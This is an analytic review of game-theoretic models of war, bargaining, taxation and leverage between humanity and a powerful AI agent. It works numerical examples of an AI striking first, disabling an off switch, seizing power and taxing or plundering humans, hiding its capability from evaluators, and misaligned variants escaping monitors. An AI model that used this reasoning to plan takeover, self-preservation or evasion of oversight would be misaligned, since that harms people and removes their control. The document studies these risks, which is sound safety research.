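Even if both sides agree on the odds, a deal can fail because one of them would later break it. Suppose the agent with a 0.6 chance of victory will have a 0.9 chance from the next period on. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period.

If humans wait, fighting later will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them in each period, so the agent will be able to take everything without provoking a war. To keep the peace now, it can offer them at most this period's resources, which are worth 1. Fighting now gives them an expected 0.3 per period for ever, which is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). This is more than 1 if γ is above 0.7, so humans that patient attack an agent that has not harmed them and would currently prefer peace.

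With a discount factor of 0.9, war now is worth 3 to humans and 5 to the agent, out of a possible total of 10. A permanent 40–60 split would be worth 4 to humans and 6 to the agent, so both would be better off than under war. But the agent could break the agreement in the next period, and humans would have no good response.

The threshold depends slightly on how the model counts the cost of war. In Fearon's own version, each side bears the cost only once, and humans fight if γ is above about 0.68.

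Political scientists call this a preventive war. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. Goldstein expects the problem to be especially severe with AI, whose abilities increase with computing power and data, sometimes suddenly. AI systems might also speed up their own development by improving themselves.

In his work on commitment problems, Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's chance of victory rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in ten equal steps, one per period. Each step weakens humans only slightly, so the agent can compensate them by conceding more in the meantime. It has to give them 57% of the resources in the first period and 30% in the tenth. After that it can take everything. The gradual rise prevents war, but humans still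 end up with nothing. Models of human leverage cover this kind of peaceful loss directly.

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. The example suggests that slowing growth could be enough to prevent war, although it wouldn't protect humans from what followed.

Some deals would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are deals over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. If an agent agrees to an off switch, it becomes weaker, and humans can use their new advantage to demand more. A compromise that allowed limited self-improvement would make the agent somewhat stronger in the next round of bargaining. The off switch is therefore difficult to bargain over, even though it is the only thing in dispute in Saklakov's model.

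### The advantage of striking first

Pre-emptive war happens because whoever attacks first is more likely to win. Unlike preventive war, it doesn't require anyone's power to change over time. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. There is no sheriff to stop them. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal can't retaliate.

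Suppose the agent would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.5 if humans did, and that each side loses 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, whoever wins. The agent then needs a share of at least 0.65 to be willing to leave humans alone. Humans will leave the agent alone only if it gets no more than 0.6, so no split satisfies both. If the agent's chances were 0.65 and 0.55 instead, any split that gave it between 0.55 and 0.65 would work. Peace fails when the gap between the agent's two chances of winning is larger than the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

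An off switch could give an agent a large advantage from moving first, since the switch works best against an agent that hasn't had time to disable it. A backup that humans could use even after an attack would reduce this advantage.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. In July 1914, European leaders apparently believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous. Whether artificial agents would differ depends on how much a surprise attack would help them, which nobody has measured.

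### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also considers why a war might escalate. Each side can fight a limited war or a total one. If both fight a limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by fighting a limited war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

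Human enemies often achieve this confidence without negotiating, by relying on limits that both recognise, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that these limits work best when they apply to both sides. AI systems might have no civilians whom humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and AI data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating comparable limits by giving AI systems their own territory, for instance in Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

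Fearon is sceptical about explanations of this type, because two sides that want the same peaceful outcome and only need to coordinate should be able to talk and agree on it. His objection is about how wars start, and talking might be harder during one, but an agent that spoke human languages could at least propose a rule. The lack of shared customs is a weaker obstacle to peace than one side's incentive to break a promise.

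### Unified sides, accurate beliefs and decisive wars

All these models treat humanity and the agent as single decision-makers. Fearon deliberately sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. In the example where the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning, suppose the leaders who decide for humanity bear none of the cost of war and gain popularity worth 0.15 to them by starting one. They will then reject any deal that gives the agent more than 0.45. The agent won't accept less than 0.5, so no deal is possible. Goldstein raises a similar possibility, that politicians make AI systems the scapegoat for lost jobs.

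The AI side could be divided too. Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight a war without a government, since most modern wars are civil wars, and that how they are organised matters less than the game they are playing. That may be true of fighting, but making peace requires someone who can hold every powerful member to the deal. If ten groups each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that they all do is about 60%. Saklakov conjectures that a single agent with an incentive to seize power could destabilise peace among many, but doesn't prove it. But a divided side is easier to defeat. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty that fails to coordinate.

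Each side also acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong, so a weak agent is safe only if it knows it is weak. Suppose the patient agent facing a 1% shutdown risk and a takeover cost of 10 thinks its chance of success is 90%, when it is really 40%. It expects to gain about 29 by confronting humans, but on average it would lose about 21. A model that used the true figure would predict cooperation, and humans who relied on it would face an attack that would probably fail but could still do great damage.

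Finally, the models assume that one war settles the dispute permanently. Fearon's later paper *Fighting rather than Bargaining* points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they continue because neither side can trust a deal. If a deal is possible after years of fighting, something must have made it more credible or more attractive than it was at the start.

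A human victory might not be permanent either, because somebody could build another powerful agent. In the preventive-war example, humans fought if their discount factor γ was above 0.7. If the postwar settlement has a 10% chance of collapsing in each period, leaving humans with nothing from then on, fighting is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9γ) and the threshold rises to about 0.78. If the chance of collapse is 30% per period, fighting is never worth more than peace, which is worth 1, however patient humans are.

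## Modelling trade, taxation and theft by a stronger agent

The models of war in the last section give humans some chance of winning. Thompson asks what his paperclip maker, which needs zinc, would do if humans had no chance of winning. He starts with humans who can still punish theft, then weakens their position in three steps. First, the agent becomes too strong to punish, although humans can still flee to a rival. Then they have nowhere to flee. Finally, the agent gets only one chance to take from them, so it has no later income to protect.

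### Sanctions and rivals

In the first case, the agent trades if humans have a credible sanction, such as a fine, a limit on electricity or computing power, or the loss of a bond the agent had posted. Thompson accepts that some theft would continue, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive. He treats pollution the same way, since a polluter uses up something people value without paying for it.

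In the second case, several equally strong agents each control a territory. An agent can take everything from the people in its own territory, or it can "skim", taking little enough that they stay. If it ever takes everything, people move to a rival's territory and don't come back. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 units once and 10 in each later period, while skimming yields 60 every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 190 and skimming is worth 600, so the agent skims.

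This protection depends on how many people can leave. If only a third of production could move, and those who stayed kept working, the agent would still earn about 67 per period after the theft. Taking everything would then be worth about 700, so the agent would do that instead of skimming. Fleeing also helps people only if the rival takes less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. Assuming a more benevolent rival brings back a little of the alignment that the model was meant to do without. People who flee must also leave their land and mines behind, so they escape plunder but are still expelled.

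### A monopolist that taxes

If the rivals collude, or one agent is far stronger than the others, humans have nowhere else to go. Following the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, Thompson argues that such an agent has an "encompassing interest" in what humans produce. It can take from everyone for as long as it likes, so anything that makes people less productive also makes the agent poorer.

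Each year the agent can buy zinc, take everything, or tax people, leaving them just enough that they still choose to produce. Let S be its gain from taking everything now, T the yearly tax, and s its yearly income after it has taken everything, when people have little reason to work. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. He also assumes that buying zinc is worth less to the agent than S, T or s, so it never trades.

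Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor. Taking everything is worth S this year and s in every later year, which adds up to S + γs/(1 − γ). The agent does at least as well by taxing when

T/(1 − γ) ≥ S + γs/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 10, the threshold is 40/90, or about 0.44, so even an agent that valued next year half as much as this year would tax.

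The threshold is higher when there is more to steal. S covers everything the agent could take at once, including buildings, machines and stockpiles, which may be worth many years of tax. If S is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to 940/990, or about 0.95.

Thompson expects a digital agent to be patient enough not to take everything at once, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But such an agent might still expect to lose power. If it has a 5% chance each year of losing everything to a rival or to a human off switch, a discount factor of 0.99 effectively becomes 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. That is just below the threshold in the example where S is 1,000, so the agent would take everything. Humans with a small chance of removing their ruler might therefore suffer more than humans with no chance.

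An agent might also limit its own power, as some human rulers have done to encourage investment. Thompson mentions a fixed tax schedule, due process before any seizure, and a cap on the agent's share. Suppose people produce 100 units under a 60% tax, but would produce 130 if they could rely on a cap of 50%. The agent would collect 65 instead of 60. But nobody could make the agent keep to the cap, and it would have more to gain by breaking it as people built up wealth. Its only reason to keep the cap would be to protect its future tax income.

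### Are humans worth more than the resources they use?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the agent is impatient. This conclusion depends on his assumption that T is larger than s. The threshold is then always below 1, so a patient enough agent will always avoid that outcome.

In his account, s is low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. But the agent could put its own machines on their land and use their energy and ore. If those machines did the work nearly as well, s would be much higher. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 60.

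| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 59 | 0.98 |
| 70 | No discount factor is high enough |

In the last row, an agent that takes everything gets 100 now and 70 a year afterwards, against 60 a year from taxing. It gets more every year by taking everything, so its patience makes no difference. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that humans stay worth more to the agent as producers than the resources they use would be worth without them.

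The premise might also hold for a while and then fail. If a patient agent's robots will be ready in twenty years, it does best to tax people until then and replace them afterwards. Its restraint during those years would therefore give people very little evidence about how it will treat them later.

Thompson expects humans to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it, even if they are worse at it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billing.

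An agent that wanted to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better than any human, so that it could spend its computing power on primes. A more capable agent would give up more by doing the maintenance itself, so it might gain more from hiring people.

Whether an agent gains by hiring humans depends on which resource it is short of. Suppose that a maintenance job takes the agent one hour on a scarce chip and 1 unit of energy, while a human worker needs no chips but uses 5 units of energy on food, heating and transport. If the agent is short of chips, hiring the human saves it a chip-hour. If it is short of energy, hiring the human uses 4 more units than doing the job itself. Salib and Goldstein say that an agent short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope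 that a very capable agent would end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, and would then be short of chips instead. That is possible, but making chips also takes energy, land and materials.

Comparative advantage is also not enough to support the tax model. It shows that two parties can gain by trading if each keeps what it owns. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty. But if Alice could instead evict Betty without penalty and earn $400 by using Betty's office for that hour, she would, despite Betty's comparative advantage. Similarly, human labour can have positive value to the agent and still be worth less than the land the workers occupy.

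Humans could sell the agent resources as well as labour. But Salib and Goldstein point out that the sale of resources gives the agent a reason for peace only until it has them. After that, its reason for peace depends on human labour again.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the agent will get only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many other agents have equally weak claims on the same people. It gains nothing by sparing them for next year, so it might be expected to take everything. Humans have one defence in the model: the agent can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet.

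Humans move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. If there is a surplus, theft is worth 100 to the agent and a purchase only 50, so it steals. If humans produce only what they need, theft is worth 10, and the agent prefers to ignore them and use its time elsewhere, which is worth 20. The agent can also pay in advance for zinc that humans will produce later. This is still worth 50, but the agent has to wait for it.

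Thompson shows that the agent pays if its discount factor over the wait is at least I/E, where I is the value of ignoring humans and E is the value of the purchase. Here I is 20 and E is 50, so the threshold is 0.4. Humans foresee this, so they produce no surplus until the agent has paid. They then deliver, because if they didn't, the agent would take what little they had.

If the agent is less patient than that, it leaves humans alone, but they still can't safely produce more than they need to survive. They would probably be much poorer than before the agent existed, so they would be debased even though nobody had robbed them.

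Like the tax result, the credit result depends on Thompson's assumption that robbing subsistence producers is worth less than ignoring them, because taking the little they have wastes energy and computing power. That makes sense if the agent wants only their small stock of zinc. If it also wants their land, robbing them might be worth 30, and the agent would then pay in advance only if its discount factor were at least 0.6. If robbing them were worth 70, which is more than the purchase is worth even with no wait, the agent would take everything.

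A second, less obvious assumption is that humans can refuse to produce, but the agent can't threaten to hurt them for refusing. An agent strong enough to rob everyone would normally be strong enough to force people to work, and the model includes no reason why it wouldn't. Refusing to work gives humans less leverage if the agent can punish them for it.

In the model's payoffs, humans who sell on credit get the full benefits of trade, while the monopolist's subjects only lose, even though Thompson presents each case as worse for humans than the one before. An agent with no stake in humans' future therefore treats them better than one with a permanent stake. This odd result arises because the monopolist's subjects have no moves, whereas the people in the credit game can stop work. If the monopolist's subjects could also strike, they might be able to bargain for lower taxes.

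### A rational autocrat is still an autocrat

The monopolist case predicts that humans survive and keep working, and that every year the agent takes 60% of what they could lose to it, without their consent. This is subjugation, so the model gives a reason to expect subjugation instead of extinction, but no reason to expect freedom. Thompson aims to show that catastrophe "is not a foregone conclusion", but the writers he is answering include Carlsmith, who warns that humans could end up permanently disempowered. People who pay taxes to a ruler they can neither remove nor leave are already disempowered in this way.

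The model ranks these people's losses from taxation and theft but doesn't measure either against the pre-AI baseline, so it doesn't determine how well they would live. If the agent's technology made them much more productive, they could pay a heavy tax and still be richer than before. But a tax-maximising agent would leave them hungry if they could work almost as hard in that state.

Thompson argues that an agent that owned people would become a "rational slave-owner". It would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased the total it could extract over time, and it would avoid torture that made them less productive. He calls this self-interest a shield against gratuitous cruelty. It wouldn't prevent cruelty that raised output, or protect anyone whose future work was worth less than their keep. Suppose a treatment uses 30 units of resources and lets a person produce an extra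 5 units a year. A patient agent would provide it if the person had twenty working years left, but not if they had two.

He also considers a self-sufficient agent that wants nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Humans could bribe it to stop, as long as both sides could define and enforce the deal without too much difficulty or expense. But an agent that really needed nothing humans had would have no reason to accept a bribe.

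### The two effects of patience

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient ruler would take everything at once. In Saklakov's confrontation model, however, patience made the agent more likely to attack.

The two results are compatible. A patient agent gives more weight to its later income, and the models differ in what threatens that income. In Saklakov's model the threat is the human off switch, so a patient agent will sacrifice a lot now to remove it. Thompson's monopolist faces no off switch and would lose later income only by ruining the people it taxes.

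Suppose an agent chooses first whether to seize power and, if it does, whether to tax people or take everything. Under human control, it earns 40 a year, with a 1% yearly risk of permanent shutdown. Seizing power always works and ends that risk. The agent can then earn 60 a year by taxing people, or 100 once and 10 a year afterwards by taking everything. The table gives the total value of each plan, minus what the agent loses in the takeover.

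| Discount factor | Loss from takeover | Comply | Take over and tax | Take over and take everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 2,010 | 5,500 | 590 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 57 | −414 | −396 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 57 | 66 | 84 |

The patient agent seizes power and then taxes the humans it governs. The impatient agent complies when a takeover is hard and plunders when it is easy. Impatience therefore protects humans while they can still make a takeover hard, but harms them if an agent ends up in charge anyway.

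If the agent could replace human production, so that taking everything brought in 70 a year afterwards, that plan would be worth 6,530 to the patient agent. It would then seize power and take everything, despite being patient.

### An agent that cannot trust its helpers

Thompson assumes the agent is strong enough to control any other system it builds. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, drops this assumption and argues that the agent might then never become dangerous.

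One model starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger party can take everything a weaker one has. An agent that is stronger than every human, and always has a use for more resources, ends up with all of them. But it must first use resources to become that strong. Suppose each tenth of humanity holds 10 units, and becoming strong enough to rob the next tenth always uses up 4. The agent gains 6 each time, so it continues until it has robbed everyone. If becoming strong enough to rob the strongest tenth used up 15 units instead, it would stop before that tenth.

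Gans then adds two assumptions about how an agent becomes stronger. It can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a system that specialises in gaining power. This helper would be stronger than the agent and have different goals, so it would keep whatever it seized and take the agent's own resources too. The paperclip maker therefore faces the same control problem with its helper that humans face with the paperclip maker, and if it recognises this, it won't switch the helper on.

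The paperclip-making agent would still build research assistants to find better ways of making paperclips, because they would have no power to rob it. It would then have to obtain its resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence couldn't make humans worse off. That doesn't follow, because trade benefits the people who take part in it but can harm others. An agent that outbid everyone for farmland would enrich the landowners but might leave their tenants with nowhere to grow food.

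The argument also holds only if the agent is almost sure that its helper would betray it. Suppose the agent has 10 units, a loyal helper would bring its total to 100, and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. If the agent's utility rises in proportion to its resources, it will switch the helper on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 10%.

Gans discusses two ways the agent might get round the problem. First, it might be better than humans at specifying a helper's goals. He doubts this would be enough, because a helper told to hand over its gains and then stop could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power. Second, the agent might improve itself without creating a separate system, keeping its original goal as it became stronger. In his model, the agent would then take everything. He leaves open whether such self-improvement is possible and says the paper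 isn't a call for complacency.

The second possibility looks serious. An agent that could foresee the effects of changing itself, like the "realistic" agents described earlier, would try to keep its goal through every improvement. It might also make copies that shared its goal and would help it without a conflict of interest. If humans discovered a reliable way to align AI systems, an already misaligned agent could use it on its helpers, which would remove the risk that had deterred it.

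### Contracts and property for AI systems

Gans says his result may fit with proposals to stop AI systems from owning property. Salib and Goldstein recommend letting them own it, because they think current law pushes humans and AI systems towards war. Under current law, AI systems belong to the companies that make them, and a company will want to switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. The system gains by resisting, and the state would side with the company.

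One model of conflict between humans and an AI is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't deter it, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

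A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution to this. Suppose that the right obliges humans to give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to an AI that obeys them. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, which is better than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans get 3,500, which is better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting, which would leave them with less than 3,000, so no transfer would satisfy both sides. The AI might also doubt that humans would go on honouring a right that always left them worse off.

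Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might earn computing time by designing a vaccine, and use that time for its own goals. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victim would have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce ordinary sales, and both sides gain from each one. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

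That calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but for an impatient enough agent, no number of exchanges would suffice. If one exchange takes place per period, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is only 300 when γ is 0.99, and it exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. The argument is much stronger if trade is large compared with what an attacker could seize. If trade brought each side 500 per period, a discount factor just above 0.9 would be enough.

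Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that granting rights would signal that humans meant to cooperate. The less trade is worth, the more reassurance the agent needs. If it expects 10,000 from a lifetime of trade, it should cooperate unless it thinks humans are more than 83% likely to attack. If it expects 5,001, it should attack even if it thinks the chance of a human attack is just 0.1%.

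To keep the peace, trade must also have no known end. Suppose both sides know that human work will be worthless to the agent after a certain date. The agent would attack on that date, so humans would attack just before it, so the agent would attack earlier still, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires an indefinite horizon. Their argument therefore depends even more on comparative advantage lasting, because a war could start as soon as both sides foresee its end.

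They also cite a review of research on trade and war, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment they cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can copy itself and may soon not need its trading partners.

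Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal for AI rights to systems of "moderate" power. Humans can control weaker systems anyway. A system strong enough to win easily, with nothing to gain from human work, would attack with or without rights ("We are dead either way"). They worry that a moderately powerful agent might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack when humans could no longer win, in which case rights would have delayed the war and made it worse.

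To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An agent would need human oversight to improve its own abilities, and the law would forbid it to buy weapons or political influence. It would have to disclose how it used its computing power, and would face severe penalties for small violations. They would also deny it the right to reproduce freely or keep its activities private. An agent with property has something to lose, so these penalties could deter it in a way they couldn't before. But this depends on Thompson's first case, in which humans can still impose credible sanctions.

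They also suggest that humans could reduce what an attacker would gain by preparing a system to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Crippling production might greatly damage the AI's plans but do much less harm to human life, which mostly runs on ordinary hardware. In the tax model, the system would lower both S and s, making it less attractive to take everything. It would protect humans only until the agent found a way to disable it or rebuild the factories.

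Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, because giving up profits from a system that humans could exploit is a convincing sign of good faith. They recognise that the rights might then be hard to withdraw, but argue that people would unite to withdraw them if an AI tried to seize power and failed. This gives no protection against a first attempt that succeeds.

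## Modelling human leverage, and why two similar models disagree

Thompson's tax model and Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights both work only if humans remain worth dealing with. Mohseni studies what happens to humans as that stops being true. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AI will need each other, so the relationship will stay good for both. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism. Mohseni's full argument against relying on one adds a fourth premise and a second conclusion to the version given earlier.

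| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The partnership lasts only while humans are better off than before AI | Definition |
| P2 | Humans are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage or the AI is sufficiently aligned | Result in the model |
| P3 | As AI grows more capable, humans cease to have enough leverage | Assumption |
| C1 | So, as AI grows more capable, the partnership lasts only while the AI stays sufficiently aligned | Follows from P1, P2 and P3 |
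| P4 | The AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned variants reliably face sanctions | Result, if variants that keep more resources spread faster |
| C2 | So, as AI grows more capable, the partnership lasts only while misaligned variants reliably face sanctions | Follows from C1 and P4 |

### The payoffs

Humans and the agent divide 1 unit of resources. A share x is again worth 1 − e^(−sx) to humans, where s is how productively they use resources. A share of x_h = 1/s restores humans to the pre-AI baseline of 0.63.

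The agent's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if humans get at least a share x̄, which is enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it achieves only a fraction θ of that, where θ measures its independence from humans. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. Its output is

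- κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄
- κθ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄

The agent's payoff is (1 − α) times this output plus α times the human payoff. The alignment α ranges from 0, for an agent that doesn't care about humans, to 1, for an agent that cares only about them.

If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff. The agent might also suffer, but Mohseni mostly assumes that it doesn't.

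### When can both sides gain?

Suppose the agent doesn't care about humans (α = 0). On its own, it would keep everything and produce κθ. If it gives humans an x below x̄, it produces κθ(1 − x), which is less than it could produce alone. If it gives them x̄ or more, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more than κθ only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h.

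So a split that benefits both sides has to give humans at least x̄, more than x_h and less than 1 − θ. Such a split exists exactly when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability, κ, cancels out of this condition because it multiplies both what the agent produces with humans and what it produces without them. An agent could become a thousand times more capable and still be able to make a good deal with humans, if it still needed them. P3 therefore depends on the assumption that more capable agents will also be more independent. Mohseni thinks this would happen if AI could do all human work, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, the agent might never become independent.

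### A peaceful bargain that harms humans

Suppose AI doubles the productivity of resources in human hands, so s is 2 and x_h is 0.5. Let x̄ be 0.3 and θ be 0.4. Since θ is less than 1 − x_h, which is 0.5, any human share between 0.5 and 0.6 benefits both sides. At 0.55, humans get a payoff of 0.67, and the agent produces 0.45κ instead of the 0.4κ it could produce alone.

But the agent would prefer to give humans 0.3, which is just enough to keep them working and lets it produce 0.7κ. The humans' payoff would then be 0.45, about 29% below the pre-AI level. If δ is 0.5, they would still accept, because refusing would leave them with 0.32.

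The outcome depends on bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. The table uses the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution with δ = 0.5.

| Agent's bargaining power (0 to 1) | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.71 or more | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Even with equal bargaining power, humans end up worse off than before AI. They do better than before only if the agent's bargaining power is below about 0.19.

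A smaller δ would help them. If a breakdown destroyed only 10% of what they had, they would reject a share of 0.3, and an agent with nearly all the bargaining power would have to offer about 0.42. That share would give them 0.57, which is what they would get by refusing and is still less than 0.63.

Making an agent this strong more dependent on humans wouldn't help them. If θ were 0, the agent couldn't produce anything without humans, but it could still keep them working by giving them a share of 0.3. Similarly, a factory owner can depend completely on workers and still pay them only enough to keep them turning up.

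Mohseni also traces one illustrative path along which the agent becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On that path, humans fall below the baseline when the agent is only about a third independent, although splits that would benefit both sides exist until it is about two-thirds independent. Similarly, in a search over 16,384 parameter combinations, a mutually beneficial split existed in 62%, but an agent with no concern for humans agreed to such a split in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges searched, so they are not probabilities.

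### Threats, competition and chokepoints

Humans could also gain leverage by threatening to damage what the agent produces. If they could destroy a fraction c of its maximum output, it would accept human shares up to 1 − θ + c. A fully independent agent would then leave humans above the baseline in the example only if c were more than 0.5. Being able to destroy 60 units of output would be enough against an agent that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000. Even when the threat worked, the arrangement would not be a mutualism, because the agent would do better without humans.

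Competition between agents for human partners protects people in Thompson's model, but here that protection is limited. Rival agents would bid up the human share, but none would offer more than 1 − θ, because above that it would do better alone. As θ approaches 1, the highest bid approaches zero. Comparative advantage has the same limit. It can show that humans add something, so that θ is below 1, but this protects them only if they add more than the share that keeps them as well off as before.

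Competition between humans weakens their bargaining position further. If several identical groups can supply what the agent needs, they will undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would without a deal. So the agent might depend heavily on human work even though no particular worker has any leverage.

Leverage then belongs to whoever controls something the agent can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls such an input. The elite stays above the baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the agent to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above it, even when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. With the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at a θ of 0.5 either.

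### How much alignment is enough?

Once θ reaches 1 and humans can't make threats, only an agent that cares about them will leave them above the baseline. Suppose it has all the bargaining power and is considering whether to raise the human share slightly above x_h. The extra resources would reduce its own output by κ per unit and raise the human payoff by s/e per unit, where e is about 2.718. It will do this only if α × s/e is more than (1 − α) × κ, which means

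α > κ/(κ + s/e)

The result depends on whether human productivity keeps up with the agent's capability.

| Capability κ | Alignment needed if s stays at 2 | Alignment needed if s is 2κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.58 |

The individual numbers mean little because α depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs. It matters more whether the requirement approaches 1. It does so only if, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the agent rises without limit relative to its value to humans at the baseline. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals.

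The last column represents the objection that keeping humans will take relatively few resources as the economy grows. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false, but points out that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. In the parameter search, about 42% of combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the agent's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value didn't grow. The case for near-perfect alignment therefore depends on the premise that this value grows, but the weaker claim that an independent agent needs some alignment doesn't.

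Training might also make an agent care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. Suppose α is 0.9, but half the weight in the agent's measure of welfare goes to something that extra resources would not change. The agent then bargains as if α were about 0.82.

### Problems on the way to independence

Humans might respond by stopping the agent from becoming more capable while they still can. This brings back Fearon's commitment problem, since humans who expect a worse deal later will halt the transition even if continuing could make both sides better off.

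A moderate amount of alignment can make a wasteful halt more likely. Mohseni gives an example with 1,681 possible future combinations of independence and bargaining power. With an unaligned agent, humans halt wastefully in 65% of them. With alignment (α) at 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because the agent already gives humans all the resources, so they have more to lose by continuing. It falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. A binding promise would also solve the problem, but humans would have to obtain it early, because their bargaining position would be weaker later.

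Humans also have to know when to halt an agent. Suppose they would stop any agent they knew to be highly capable, but such agents are rare enough that humans let any agent that seems weak continue. A highly capable agent values continuing at 10 units. Hiding its ability uses 1 unit and fails 60% of the time. Hiding therefore gains it 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units on average, so it hides. An aligned agent has at least as strong a reason to hide, because it also values what it could do for humans. In this model, then, hiding is not evidence of misalignment.

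Mohseni concludes that evaluations would then fail to reveal capability. That is too strong if evaluators catch 60% of the agents that hide their capability. If one agent in ten were highly capable, about 4% of those that passed as weak would be highly capable, so humans would still learn something from a test. The sensible lesson is that a rule to halt every capable agent, aligned or not, gives all of them a reason to underperform.

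### Selection among AI variants

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the "agent" in the model may be a changing population. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 30% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability 0.8 and remove half its resources, so it loses 40% on average. That is more than the 30% the aligned variants give up, so it grows more slowly and dies out. If the chance of detection falls to 0.5, it loses only 25% on average, grows faster than the aligned variants and replaces them.

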